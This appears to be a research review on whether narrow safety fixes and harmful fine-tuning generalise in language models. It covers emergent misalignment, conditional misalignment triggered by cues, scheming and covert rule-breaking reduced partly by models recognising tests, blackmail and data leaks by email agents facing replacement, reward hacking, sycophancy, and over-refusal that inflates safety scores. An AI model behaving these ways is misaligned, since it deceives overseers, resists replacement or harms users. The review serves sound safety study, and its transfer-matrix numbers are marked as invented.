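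*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) found that harmful fine-tuning spreads less to prompts that are further from the training data. The researchers collected 822 real user prompts that a model could plausibly answer in a harmful way. Before training, they used the original model's activations to measure how far each prompt lay from the centre of the harmful training data. After training, the correlation between a prompt's distance and how evil the answer was averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset (−1 would be a perfect inverse ranking). If fine-tuning had simply replaced the assistant with a villain, the answers should have been evil wherever there was an opportunity, regardless of distance.

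For comparison, they told four untrained models to act evil. The average correlation was −0.08, from which they conclude that emergent misalignment is not a general change of persona. But the correlation varied widely between models. It was +0.69 for Gemma and −0.66 for Olmo, and the Olmo correlation is as strong as the one after harmful fine-tuning.

Their experiments on format are more convincing. When they changed the format of training examples but kept the content, such as by turning bad medical advice into code, misalignment on the usual questions fell by 52.5% on average. They also extracted a "misalignment direction" from a model trained on insecure code and removed it from a copy trained on bad medical advice. Misalignment rose from 4.48% to 15.28%, which shouldn't have happened if both datasets had strengthened one shared character.

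These results best fit a mixed account, in which harmful training probably strengthens characters that the model already has, but the training data determines which ones and where they appear. Harmful behaviour seems to spread easily across topics but less easily across forms. Refusal training showed the same pattern in the past-tense experiments.

### Whether the broad solution is easier to learn

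Another explanation is that broad misalignment is easier to induce in a model than misalignment confined to one task, as Soligo and colleagues argued in a 2026 paper cited by Li and colleagues. To give harmful advice only about medicine, a model must learn both to give harmful advice and to limit it to that subject.

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, looked for counterexamples by varying the learning schedule for one narrow dataset. They hoped to find a version of the model that fit the data equally well but behaved better elsewhere, and found no strong examples. This supports the idea only mildly, because they searched with one dataset and many possible solutions remain untested.

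Schreiber and Goldstein's results complicate this explanation. They saved copies of each model during training and found that the models had learned 93% of the insecure-code task on average before any significant misalignment appeared. In one run, DeepSeek-V3.1 had reached that level by step 8 of 40 and was still behaving normally. So a nearly complete narrow solution exists, and the models reach it before the broad one. This doesn't quite conflict with Zhang and colleagues' finding, because they wanted a narrow solution that fitted the data fully, and the early copies hadn't finished learning. Perhaps training reaches the narrow solution sooner but eventually settles on the broad one.

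Ease of learning can't by itself explain why harmful training spreads more than repairs do, because the same argument applies to repairs. For harmful training to spread more, the broad bad solution must be more available to the model than the broad good one, just as a policy's starting weight decides which of several equally rewarded policies takes over.

Pretraining could produce such a difference. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) studied small models on artificial tasks, each with a normal and a "misaligned" version, and varied how much of the misaligned version was in the pretraining data. For the harder of two tasks, more exposure made the later harmful training spread further. The ratio of this spread to the effect on the trained task rose from about 0.20 to about 0.37. Real models are exposed to many consistent villains in fiction, but it is much less clear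 whether fiction also contains an equally consistent character who handles private data discreetly and ignores planted instructions.

### How much a repair has left to teach

A third explanation is that a model that already behaves well learns little from repair examples. In supervised fine-tuning, the gradient on the score of each desired token is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives that token. Suppose a safe model gives the next word of a refusal a probability of 0.99 and the next word of a harmful answer a probability of 0.05. The values of 1 − p are then 0.01 and 0.95, so the gradient is 95 times as large for the harmful word. A thousand ordinary refusals may therefore change a safe model less than a handful of harmful answers.

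On this account, narrow good training should spread widely in a model that starts out bad. Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested almost exactly this in *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas*. They fine-tuned a small base model to be helpful without any safety training, and more than 90% of its responses to a general set of harmful requests were unsafe. They then trained copies on 500 ordinary helpful examples and 500 safety examples from one category, either harassment or illegal acts. Before this training, they removed examples that also belonged to a category they wanted to hold back.

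All the narrowly trained copies improved in every category, including the held-back ones. Even in the copy that improved least, the rate of harmful responses fell by about 56 percentage points, around 60% of the possible improvement. A model could do well on a test made up of harmful requests by refusing everything, but the 500 helpful examples make it unlikely that this explains the whole gain. The training and test requests took much the same form, so the result mostly shows transfer across topics.

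Even good examples can teach behaviour that spreads too far. In *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026), every training example was appropriate in its own setting, so a developer checking each one separately would have found no problem. But the models carried the behaviour into settings where it was wrong. The rate of misaligned answers about gender equality rose from 0.6–3.4%, depending on the model, to 29.2–51.1%.

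### Which effects researchers notice

The asymmetry may partly reflect how people interpret the numbers. If a repair removed 6% of a neighbouring failure, most researchers would say it hadn't transferred. But if harmful training makes a model that always behaved well behave badly 6% of the time, that counts as emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues found this rate on the questions they had fixed in advance. Their result doesn't show that harm generalises better than good behaviour, though it is more worrying than a failed repair because a 6% chance of a hostile answer is intolerable in a product.

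Benefits are also hard to detect, because a well-trained model already scores near zero on most measures of hostility, deception or power-seeking. Training can make those scores worse but hardly better. If such a model were given narrow training on good behaviour, the same tests would show almost no improvement, however far the effects had spread.

Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, used prompting or training to change one of 24 good and bad traits at a time, and measured the effect on all the others rather than selecting striking cases. Across 237 successful runs, the other traits moved about a quarter as far as the target. The ratio was similar whether the researchers raised or lowered a trait, though only 21 runs lowered one. Raising and lowering traits aren't the same as harming and repairing a model, but if bad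 traits spread far more than good ones, one would expect some sign of it here.

They also found that the effect of training a harmful trait on a benign one poorly predicts the reverse effect. For example, if training a model to be spiteful makes it less cooperative, training it to cooperate may not make it less spiteful. For supervised fine-tuning, the correlation between such mirrored effects was only 0.18. Training some benign traits also had unwelcome effects. Training for cooperation, for instance, raised compliance with harmful requests by 0.84 standard deviations.

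### Repairing emergent misalignment

Emergent misalignment is a useful test of repairs because the misaligned model has plenty of room to improve. Wang and colleagues found that a small, narrow repair spread broadly in a GPT-4o model that had become misaligned after training on insecure code. Fine-tuning it on about 120 examples of secure code cut misalignment to 0.1%, which amounted to a single ambiguous answer. The same amount of correct health advice, which is unrelated to code, cut it to 0.5%.

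The model repaired with health advice still wrote insecure code more often than the one repaired with secure code. On a wider set of tests, some kinds of misbehaviour remained slightly above their original level even after 180 training steps. Wang and colleagues caution that so little retraining may not correct other misaligned behaviours.

Other attempts have been less encouraging. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) misaligned a 14-billion-weight Qwen model with risky financial advice. At first, 40 safe examples seemed to cure it, and it resisted a second round of harmful training. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and when the researchers matched the lengths, the rapid recovery largely disappeared and they could misalign the repaired model again. In *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026), training on one harmless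 task partly reversed misalignment caused by data about unpopular tastes but had no effect on misalignment caused by bad medical advice. The task helped only where the harmful training had damaged the model's ability to do it. So benign data isn't a general cure, and some apparent cures may only change the model's style.

Dubiński and colleagues, several of whom co-wrote the original study, tested whether repaired models were still misaligned in situations resembling the harmful training. They call this conditional misalignment. They examined three interventions: mixing the bad data with good data, training on good data afterwards, and changing the training prompts so that the bad behaviour looks acceptable. The table gives the share of misaligned answers to the usual questions, first without and then with a cue from the training data, such as a request to format the answer like code.

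| Intervention | Model | Plain questions | Questions with a cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixing 20% insecure code with ordinary chat | GPT-4o | under 0.4% | 22.3% |
| Mixing 20% insecure code with ordinary chat | GPT-4.1 | under 2.1% | 31.2% |
| Training afterwards on 10,000 good chat examples | GPT-4o | near 0% | 0.41% |
| Having users request insecure code for teaching | GPT-4.1 | near 0% | 7.1% |

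The mixing results are the most worrying, because real training data is always a mixture. Even when 90% of the training examples were insecure code, GPT-4o looked fine on the plain questions. The chat examples evidently taught it to behave well in chat, but not when a request looked like code. The same thing happened when the good and bad examples were both recipes and only the fish dishes contained poison. The model gave no misaligned answers to general questions, but gave them up to 8.7% of the time when a question mentioned fishing or the sea.

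Training on good data afterwards removed most of the conditional misalignment, a far better result than the paper's summary suggests. The rate of misaligned answers with the cue was 0.41%, compared with more than 20% for models trained on mixtures. Some misalignment survived, since 0.41% is about ten times the rate without the cue and the original GPT-4o scored zero. The training worked even though none of the 10,000 chat examples was chosen to look like the insecure code, but it took about 80 times as many examples as Wang and colleagues needed to pass the plain test.

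The third intervention includes inoculation prompting, in which developers add an instruction during training that accounts for the bad behaviour, so that learning it is less likely to change the model's character. Anthropic has used it to train its models. In one experiment, researchers used such an instruction while training GPT-4.1 to give obviously wrong answers to trivia questions. When they later repeated the instruction with unrelated questions, 11.6% of the model's answers were misaligned if it had been trained on its own responses, and 21.6% if it had been trained on another model's. In other experiments, harmless instructions that resembled the original, or even contradicted it, also brought the bad behaviour back.

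Conditional misalignment is another instance of the coverage problem. In a more realistic case, chat-style safety training fixed MacDiarmid and colleagues' reward-hacking model only in chat.

### Different checkpoints, different directions

The same harmful data can have opposite effects on different versions of a model. Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, took a series of checkpoints (copies saved throughout pretraining) of the open model OLMo3 and fine-tuned each on insecure code. They then measured the change in the probability of choosing misaligned answers to general questions. Some checkpoints became more misaligned and others became slightly safer, with the direction switching repeatedly across the series.

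Wen and colleagues saw similar jumps in simpler tests. In one, the model had to do sums after seeing worked examples whose answers happened to be 1, 2, 3 and so on, so it could wrongly continue the sequence instead of adding. The 32-billion-weight OLMo3 got 81% right after 2.17 trillion tokens of pretraining, 0% after 2.19 trillion and 81.7% after 2.21 trillion. Its scores on standard benchmarks were steady throughout. The researchers suspect that general and shallow ways of solving a problem compete for space in the network, and that recent training data determines which one dominates.

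The effects of good training vary in the same way. They gave two checkpoints identical post-training, with 1,000 safety examples among 50,000, and tested them with prefilling attacks. The checkpoint from 4.5 trillion tokens of pretraining scored 53% for robustness, and the one from 4.9 trillion scored 21%. Most experiments on both emergent misalignment and repairs use a single starting model, so their results could have been quite different a few weeks earlier or later in that model's pretraining.

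### How much of the asymmetry is real

Harmful behaviour spreads from narrow training more readily than good behaviour does in the situation developers usually face, where the model already behaves well and so can get much worse but only a little better. This isn't established as a general rule, because Del Pinal and colleagues' unsafe model and OpenAI's misaligned GPT-4o both improved broadly after narrow training.

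Lack of room to improve can't be the whole explanation either, because the models in the prompt-injection and past-tense experiments had plenty of it on the neighbouring failures. These failures mostly involve a change of form or setting, and harmful training also spreads much less across such changes.

Nobody seems to have directly compared how far the effects of harmful and corrective training spread. The comparison would start with a model that misbehaves about half the time on every test, and train one copy on bad examples and another on good ones, with the same prompts, response lengths and number of examples. Repeating this from several checkpoints would show whether harm really spreads further, or whether it only appears to because researchers have mostly started with models that had more room to get worse than to improve.

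## What makes a fix carry over to other failures

When a narrow repair and a general one get the same score, a developer can't tell which the model has learned. One remedy is to score fixes on more varied tests, so that narrow repairs do badly. Another is to teach the model the reasons behind the behaviour, in the hope that it will apply them where it has no examples. The evidence for varied tests is more consistent, but it mostly concerns different tests of the same failure. Teaching reasons has sometimes improved behaviour in situations very unlike the training data, though researchers disagree about how reliably.

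### Scoring a fix on several tests

Chen and colleagues compared narrow and broad scoring in their August 2026 study of AI agents that search for fixes. The agents saw their scores but never the test questions, so they couldn't train a model on the answers. But a fix could still suit the quirks of a single benchmark, as happened with the prompt-injection fix described at the start.

The researchers repeated this experiment with three larger teams working on jailbreaks, and scored each team on a different benchmark. The median agent's best method closed 69.3% of the headroom on HarmBench, 24.2% on JailbreakBench and 79.2% on StrongREJECT. They then ran each team's winning fix on three tests not used in its score. For all three teams, the average change was within 0.03 of zero. One of the three tests checked whether the model still answered harmless requests, so more refusals could have offset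 a safety gain in the average. But two of the three scores fell for every team, so at least one of the two unseen jailbreak tests got worse each time. The teams trained and scored 453 methods between them, so too little searching is unlikely to be the explanation.

In the main experiments, each fix had to improve three to five benchmarks at once. The jailbreak set, for example, covered attached strings, role-play and reworded requests. The score was the geometric mean of the headroom closed on each benchmark:

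score = (c₁ × c₂ × … × cₙ)^(1/n)

Suppose one fix closes 80% of the headroom on the first of three benchmarks and 2% on each of the other two, while another closes 30% on all three. Their ordinary averages are close, at 28% and 30%, but their geometric means are about 7% and 30%, so the search strongly favours the second fix. A fix that leaves even one benchmark unimproved scores zero.

The improvement on all ten held-out benchmarks is unlikely to be luck. If each result had been equally likely to be better or worse, independently of the others, all ten would have been better only about once in a thousand attempts.

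These results show transfer between tests of the same failure. Some of the tests were quite different from each other, since the held-out jailbreak test used an unfamiliar family of attacks and the held-out prompt-injection test involved an agent with tools. But Chen and colleagues measured each fix only against the failure it targeted. They didn't check whether training against deception also reduced sycophancy, for example, so these experiments can't show whether a fix for one of the ten failures helps with the other nine.

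Beyond a certain point, higher benchmark scores also seemed to stop improving results in open-ended audits. The researchers ran these audits for deception and prompt injection, using four methods from different points in the ranking for each. On a scale from 1 to 10, where lower is safer, the untrained model scored 7.5 for deception. A method near the bottom of the ranking scored 8.1, one near the middle 5.4 and the top method 5.7. For prompt injection, the untrained model scored 8.7, the middle method 2.5 and the top method 2.1. Four methods per failure are too few to establish a pattern, but the later gains may have been mostly specific to the benchmarks.

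The type of training also mattered. When the researchers allowed only supervised fine-tuning against sycophancy, the best fixes closed 37% to 41% of the headroom on a test of flattering feedback, but less than 2% on a test of personal advice. Without that restriction, the best fix closed 68% on the feedback test and 33% on the advice test. This fix steered the model's activations away from sycophancy, then trained the original model to match the steered version's word probabilities. Each figure comes from one search, and the researchers didn't run the held-out test on these fixes. Still, the personal-advice test was part of the score throughout, so including a test in the score doesn't guarantee that the training can improve the result.

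The agents also built training data on which narrow rules would fail. One of their methods targeting deception planted a false statement in some prompts and a true one in otherwise identical prompts. The model had to correct the false statements and accept the true ones. If trained only on the false ones, it could have learned to contradict anything a user added to a question. About 55% of all the agents' methods used near-identical pairs like these.

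### Repairing ten failures at once

Chen and colleagues also had agents repair ten kinds of failure together, in open models with 32 billion and 72 billion weights. An auditing model held 548 adversarial conversations with each repaired model, and a judge rated the results on ten dimensions, including deception, sycophancy and child safety. The combined score was

score = share of dimensions improved × geometric mean of the headroom closed on those dimensions

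A fix that closed 80% of the headroom on one dimension and did nothing for the other nine would score only 8%.

On the 32-billion-parameter model, 116 of 340 fixes improved all ten dimensions, as did 141 of 227 on the larger model. Small trade-offs were common. Help with harmful activities got worse most often, in 135 of the 340 fixes. Large trade-offs were rare, and in most cases the ten repairs were compatible.

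Coexistence isn't evidence of transfer here, because all ten dimensions counted towards the score and the agents could create training data for each of them. To test transfer, the researchers would have to leave one dimension out of the search and measure it afterwards.

All ten scores can also rise together just because a model refuses more. The researchers rejected 73 of the 340 fixes, and 69 of the 73 involved over-refusal. The table compares how much headroom was closed by the best fix they accepted and by the highest-scoring one they rejected.

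| Dimension | Best accepted fix | Highest-scoring rejected fix |
|---|---|---|
| Help with harmful activities | 9.4% | 43.2% |
| Sycophancy or delusion | 16.7% | 64.5% |
| Harassment or hate | 32.5% | 88.3% |
| Child safety | 37.8% | 30.9% |
| Combined score for all ten | 21.6% | 48.0% |

A developer who looked only at the safety scores would have chosen the rejected fix. Adding more varied safety tests doesn't solve this problem, because blanket refusal raises the scores on nearly all of them. At least one test has to reward the model for helping.

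The same approach nearly matched Anthropic's own training on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. Claude Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 sets of training data in about 60 hours. After training on the best set, which contained around 2,400 examples, the early version scored 65% on alignment, compared with 72% for the released version. The early version had already received some safety training, and the researchers haven't tested whether the improvement would survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

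### Documents about the intended behaviour

Synthetic document training uses generated articles, stories and reports to teach a model what its developer wants. Researchers call it midtraining when it happens between pretraining and the later training on conversations. The idea is that a model will learn more from examples of a behaviour if it already knows the reasons for that behaviour.

Kutasov and colleagues generated documents about Claude's constitution and stories about AIs that behave well. The best version cut the blackmail rate in the staged email scenario by 71%, from 65% to 19%, although the constitution doesn't discuss such scenarios. The advice conversations described earlier reduced misbehaviour to about 1%, but that was an average over three honeypots and started from a much lower rate, so the two results aren't directly comparable.

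Models learned the constitution's contents better from documents than from the same material in chat form. The researchers suspect that training on chats full of unfamiliar claims may teach a model that the assistant makes things up. Models that recalled more of the constitution also did better on the blackmail test. This is only modest evidence against the researchers' worry that a model might memorise the constitution without acting on it, because the amount of training varied between models and could have improved both recall and test results.

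Adding about 12,000 stories to the other documents cut misbehaviour by a further factor of 1.3 to 3. The stories described the AI's reasoning as well as its actions, and many showed it setting boundaries or staying calm in difficult conversations. The researchers don't know whether those details matter or whether any stories about a kind, ethical AI would have the same effect.

The improvement also lasted through later training. The researchers trained four versions of a smaller Claude model with reinforcement learning, and those already trained on constitution documents kept their advantage. But the reinforcement learning used only harmlessness tasks, which would tend to support what the documents taught.

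### How documents change what examples teach

In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) showed that documents can determine which general lesson a model takes from narrow examples. They trained two copies of Llama 3.1 8B on documents explaining a set of cheese preferences. One copy's documents explained the preferences by the idea that affordable things are better, and the other's by the idea that American things are better. They then trained both copies on identical chats expressing the preferences, such as liking cream cheese more than Brie. Afterwards, the first copy preferred cheaper options in art, fashion and transport, while the second gave more pro-American answers to political questions.

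They then applied the method to a safety problem in which a model acting as a company's email agent discovers that it may be replaced and has a chance to leak data or endanger an employee. The documents explained why fear of being shut down can distort judgement and why good ends don't justify harmful means. The later training examples were single-turn conversations with written reasoning, so the model never practised working as an agent. The table shows how often the model misbehaved.

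| Training | Qwen2.5 32B | Qwen3 32B |
|---|---|---|
| Neither documents nor examples | 68% | 54% |
| Examples only | 48% | 14% |
| Documents, then examples | 5% | 7% |

For Qwen2.5, the examples alone achieved 29% of the possible improvement, and adding documents raised this to 93%. Documents alone achieved far less than the combination. For Qwen3, the examples alone achieved most of the improvement. With up to 80,000 examples, its misbehaviour fell close to zero with or without documents, so the test could no longer show a benefit from adding documents at that scale.

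Li and colleagues also tested whether reasons work better than rules. They wrote three specifications with the same five core rules. The first had only the rules, the second explained the values behind them, and the third divided them into more detailed rules. Both longer versions reduced misbehaviour, but explanations were better at preventing the model from reinterpreting its safety rules to justify a harmful act. In Qwen2.5, the rate of such reinterpretation fell from 20% to 2% with explanations and to 12% with detailed rules. The experiment supports giving reasons, but it also supports covering more cases. The bias research likewise gave little sign that teaching a general procedure is enough.

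### Why OpenAI's documents had little effect

*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch. About 1% of the data consisted of documents describing AIs that faced high-stakes choices and chose well. These documents reduced how often the models chose the misaligned action from 45% to 9% on two-option questions about similar scenarios, and from 40% to 6% on questions from a textbook that the documents hadn't covered. After identical post-training, and with a system prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the rate on the first set of questions was still lower with the documents, at 9% compared with 34%.

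OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) compared three copies of a model similar to o4-mini. One was trained on 340 million tokens of these documents about well-behaved AIs, one on documents about badly behaved AIs, and one on neither. All three then received reasoning training. On questions like those of Tice and colleagues, the copy trained on good behaviour did best and the one trained on bad behaviour did worst, though the differences were smaller. On most chat tests, the two kinds of document had similar effects, and on agent tests, the three copies' average scores didn't differ significantly.

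The table sets out the main differences between the four studies.

| Study | Documents | Later training | Tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kutasov and colleagues | Claude's constitution and stories | General chat and agent data, then harmlessness tasks | Honeypots and an audit |
| Li and colleagues | Explanations of a specification | Conversations following the specification | Email agent facing replacement |
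| Tice and colleagues | AIs choosing well in risky scenarios | Conversations, including safety examples | Two-option questions |
| OpenAI | Same collection as Tice and colleagues | Mathematics, coding and reasoning, no safety training | Questions, chat and agent tasks |

Differences in later training probably explain much of the disagreement. Li and colleagues found that documents did little without examples of the intended behaviour, and OpenAI left such examples out to measure the effect of the documents alone. OpenAI's reasoning training also rewarded correct answers and working code, so it did not specifically reward using what the documents had taught. Kutasov and colleagues, by contrast, followed their documents with training that at least partly rewarded good conduct.

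The documents also differed in that OpenAI's described various fictional AIs, whereas Anthropic's described the values of the assistant the model would become. The amount of text can't explain the result, because OpenAI used about eight times as many tokens as the 41 million in Li and colleagues' email experiment.

The studies disagree less when the tests are similar. OpenAI's agent tests measured different things from Anthropic's, such as secret rule-breaking and cheating on impossible coding tasks, but OpenAI also ran a blackmail scenario close to the one in the Anthropic work. In that scenario, the copy trained on good behaviour did better than the copy trained on bad behaviour, but both did better than the copy trained on neither. Some of the benefit may come from training on documents about AI misconduct, whether or not the AI in them behaves well. Kutasov and colleagues compared training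 on their documents with training on none, so their blackmail result could include some of this effect.

Nobody has yet varied the documents, the later training and the tests one at a time in the same model. Repeating OpenAI's experiment with a modest amount of safety training after the documents would be a good start.

### How a few contrary examples override the documents

*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) varied the later training more systematically. It used an invented job in which the model assigns crews to trading voyages, and can either follow a charter about fair allocation or choose the cheapest crew. The researchers trained GLM-4.5-Air (about 110 billion weights) on 190 million tokens about the charter. They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 assignments where both approaches gave the same answer, and tested it on assignments where the answers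 differed.

The model followed the charter 90% of the time. When the researchers replaced just 164 of the assignments with ones that favoured the cheapest crew, the rate dropped to 13%. In conversation, the model still described and endorsed the charter about as often as before, so it hadn't forgotten the charter's contents.

This fits the account of competing policies. Documents can give one policy an initial advantage, but that advantage matters much less once a few examples reward only the other policy. Baines and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning here, so the mathematics of reward doesn't apply exactly.

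Documents were also a weak substitute for missing examples. The researchers fine-tuned models on assignments that demonstrated five of the charter's seven clauses. On the other two, GLM-4.5-Air was right 53% of the time with the documents and 19% without them. For a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model, the rates were 37% and 26%. The documents contained worked examples of these two clauses, and the benefit shrank in both models when the researchers replaced the examples with general descriptions. In a second setting, about an invented programming language, fine-tuning demonstrated only some of the rules, and models used the remaining rules less often afterward.

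Baines and colleagues also repeated both of the experiments by Li and colleagues. For the cheese preferences, they asked whether documents and examples achieve more together than their separate effects would suggest:

interaction = both − examples only − documents only + neither

Each term is the model's score for the intended value after that training. Across six models and two values, seven of the twelve interactions were positive, one of them barely, and the other five were indistinguishable from zero. For the email agent, the large benefit was confirmed when all the examples were good. But with 2% contrary examples, misbehaviour in Qwen2.5 rose from 6% to 31%. Without documents it was 65%, so the documents still gave considerable protection.

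Most of these results come from a single training run per condition, and AI companies may have better methods than the public ones that Baines and colleagues used. But real training data is bound to contain some examples that conflict with a developer's principles, so the sensitivity to 2% conflicting data is a serious concern.

In *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), researchers trained Llama 3.3 70B on about 200 million tokens of documents presenting reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour, because it helps developers find weaknesses in their tests. Reward hacking still led to emergent misalignment. Inoculation prompting conveys much the same idea but has worked better, perhaps because its instruction is present while the model learns to cheat.

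### Training against scheming

In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception, reported a fix that appeared to transfer broadly. They trained OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini against scheming, in which a model appears to cooperate while secretly pursuing another goal. The method, deliberative alignment, taught the models to recall and reason about a set of written principles before acting. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* reports that the rate of covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule, fell from 13% to 0.4% in o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% in o4-mini, a reduction of about 97% in each. Digital Watch's *Researchers for OpenAI and Apollo find scheming behaviour in frontier AI models* reports that these tests were out-of-distribution.

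However, the trained models also recognised more often that they were being tested. The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure genuine AI alignment* reports that the researchers showed this evaluation awareness itself reduces scheming. Part of the improvement may therefore appear only during tests.

Awareness can't easily explain the whole fall, though. Suppose a model never schemes when it recognises a test, and schemes as often as before when it doesn't. Awareness alone could then cut scheming by 97% only if the share of tests the model failed to recognise also fell by 97%. If that share fell by less, the training would account for part of the improvement.

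The training may work less well in ordinary use. *OpenAI and Apollo Research Find Scheming Across Leading AI Models*, a summary on the news aggregator Particle.news, says that deception only halved in scenarios representative of real ChatGPT use. If that is right, the training carried over much better between staged tests than from those tests to everyday conversations. In the talk *Can you just train models not to scheme?*, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research said the study covered the easy case, because nothing had encouraged the models to resist the training. A model trying to preserve a hidden goal might respond differently.

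### When a general method spreads the wrong behaviour

Broad transfer is useful only if the right behaviour spreads. Consistency training, for example, teaches a model to respond the same way to related prompts. In one version, the researcher records the model's answer to a question, adds a misleading cue to the question, and trains the model to give the original answer. This method needs no human labels and could work on any subject.

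Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, tested seven such methods on 108 models in which they had planted faults. The table shows the average change in the misbehaviour rate, in percentage points, for the version that matches answers and one that matches activations.

| Planted fault | Matching answers | Matching activations |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | −48.5 | −55.2 |
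| Emergent misalignment | −17.5 | −17.2 |
| Sycophancy | +10.0 | +18.8 |

The increase in sycophancy from matching answers was not statistically reliable, but the other five changes were. The training targets were the model's own answers to plain questions. Many of those answers were already sycophantic, so the method taught the model to be sycophantic more consistently. Earlier researchers reduced sycophancy with the same methods, but they started from models whose plain answers were mostly good. Some agents in the automated-researcher study also relied on the model's plain answers being mostly good when they trained it to stand by the true answers it gave without pressure.

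Ordinary chat training seems to offer some protection. With the methods that choose or rewrite a model's own answers, sycophancy rose by 19.8 points on average in Llama base models but hardly changed in the versions Meta had trained as assistants. The faults were also artificial, so the effect may be weaker in commercial models.

Africa and Mani found a more general side effect when they used StrongREJECT to check whether the models had become more willing to answer harmful requests. The average score for harmful answers rose from 0.003 to 0.113. The score increased in 489 of 494 runs, including many in which the planted fault had become less common.

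## How to test whether a fix transfers

Africa and Mani found their side effect only because they tested for a behaviour that the training didn't target. A developer can do this systematically by listing the neighbouring failures that matter, keeping them out of the training data, and measuring them before and after training. The hard parts are choosing the neighbours, choosing what to compare the fixed model with, and collecting enough answers to detect a small change.

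### Choose the neighbours before training

The developer should list the failures to test before training starts, because afterwards they may be tempted to pick whichever ones happened to improve. The list should cover several distances from the target. If the fix targets role-play jailbreaks, a role-play with a new plot is very close, requests in another language or tense are further away, and a harmful request to an agent with tools is further still. The list should also include something the fix shouldn't affect, such as agreement with users' false claims. If that changes too, the training probably affected the model's behaviour more generally.

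*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) applies each attack technique to every kind of harm. A developer who trains a fix on role-play requests about fraud can do the same, testing it on role-play requests about drugs, translated requests about fraud, and translated requests about drugs. The results show whether the fix fails on new topics, new forms, or only when both change.

At least one neighbouring case in the test should be one where a narrow rule and the intended rule give different answers, such as a harmful request that contains no alarming words. Otherwise, a model that has learned only the narrow rule can pass, even on a topic far from its training data. In *Generalization Analogies*, Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023) trained reward models, which judge which of two responses is better, on one kind of instruction and tested them on another, across 69 such changes. A model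 trained on Python programming judged answers about US history with 84% accuracy, but models trained on ordinary instructions often failed when the prompt mentioned a reward for answering incorrectly. They had partly learned to prefer text that resembled the internet, and on most topics that rule picks the same answer as following the instruction. The researchers made a benchmark from the 15 hardest changes, and even the better training methods scored near chance or worse on six of them.

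### Hold out whole families

If a developer splits a collection of jailbreaks at random, near-copies of the training prompts end up in the test set. The developer can instead hold out an entire family of jailbreaks from training and test on that. Image recognition researchers faced this problem earlier. In *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) noted that researchers had tested most defences against only one mathematical class of small changes to an image. When they tried other attacks, including four new ones, existing defences gave little protection.

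With four families, the developer can train four versions of a fix, each on three families, and test each version on the family left out. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) used this procedure for a detector of attempts to extract a model's system prompt. On average, the detector caught 99.98% of attacks from the left-out family, with no false alarms. A detector only has to classify prompts, and the four families may have looked much alike to it, so this result is less remarkable than it would be for a fine-tuned model.

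Leaving one family of failures out of training at a time shows whether broad training carries over to a family it didn't include. To find out how far training on a single family spreads, the developer should train on each family separately and test on all of them.

### Build a transfer matrix

In a transfer matrix, each row is a fix, each column is a failure, and each cell gives how much of the possible improvement on that failure the fix achieved. The diagonal shows how well each fix worked on its own target, and the other cells show transfer. Chand and colleagues collected the data for such a matrix with four types of bias, and Raj and colleagues collected the row for training on gender. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) tested transfer between biases caused by misleading cues, using changes to the model's activations.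 A change designed for one bias had some effect on others, but always worked best on the bias it was designed for.

The numbers in this example are invented.

| Fix trained against | Role-play | Attached strings | Past tense | Translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play | 90% | 40% | 30% | 2% |
| Attached strings | 30% | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| Past tense | 20% | 20% | 30% | 20% |
| Translation | 50% | 40% | 0% | 60% |

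To choose between the fixes, a developer might reduce each row to a single score. The winner depends on which score the developer picks.

| Fix trained against | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Worst column | Coverage-weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play | 40.5 | 21.6 | 2 | 21.6 |
| Attached strings | 32.5 | 27.1 | 10 | 27.1 |
| Past tense | 22.5 | 22.1 | 20 | 22.1 |
| Translation | 37.5 | 0 | 0 | 37.0 |

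The role-play fix has the highest arithmetic mean, largely because it scores 90% on its own target, but it barely helps with translated requests. The attached-string fix has the highest geometric mean and improves every column at least somewhat. The past-tense fix has the highest minimum across columns, but it never closes more than 30% in any of them.

For jailbreaks, the worst column is probably the most relevant, because an attacker can try each family and keep the one that works. An arithmetic mean weighted by how often each failure occurs would be better for failures that ordinary users run into.

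All these scores include the target, so they mix the fix's direct effect with its transfer. Without the target, the averages are 30% for the translation fix, 24% for role-play, 23% for attached strings and 20% for past tense. Only the translation fix helps much with translated requests, so that failure probably needs its own training data.

The translation fix has the largest average transfer but a geometric mean of zero, because one column didn't change. Chen and colleagues wanted to avoid this kind of zero when they scored ten failures together. They explain that most of the ten were already close to safe in the untrained model, so a fix could easily leave one unchanged. This is surprising, because their untrained 32-billion-parameter model averaged 6.2 on a scale where 1 is safest and 10 is worst. Noise is a better reason, since with ten columns an unlucky sample could push a small real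 gain to zero or below and wipe out the whole score.

Under their coverage-weighted score, the combined score described earlier, the translation fix loses a quarter of its score for the unmoved column instead of all of it:

3/4 × (50 × 40 × 60)^(1/3) = 37.0

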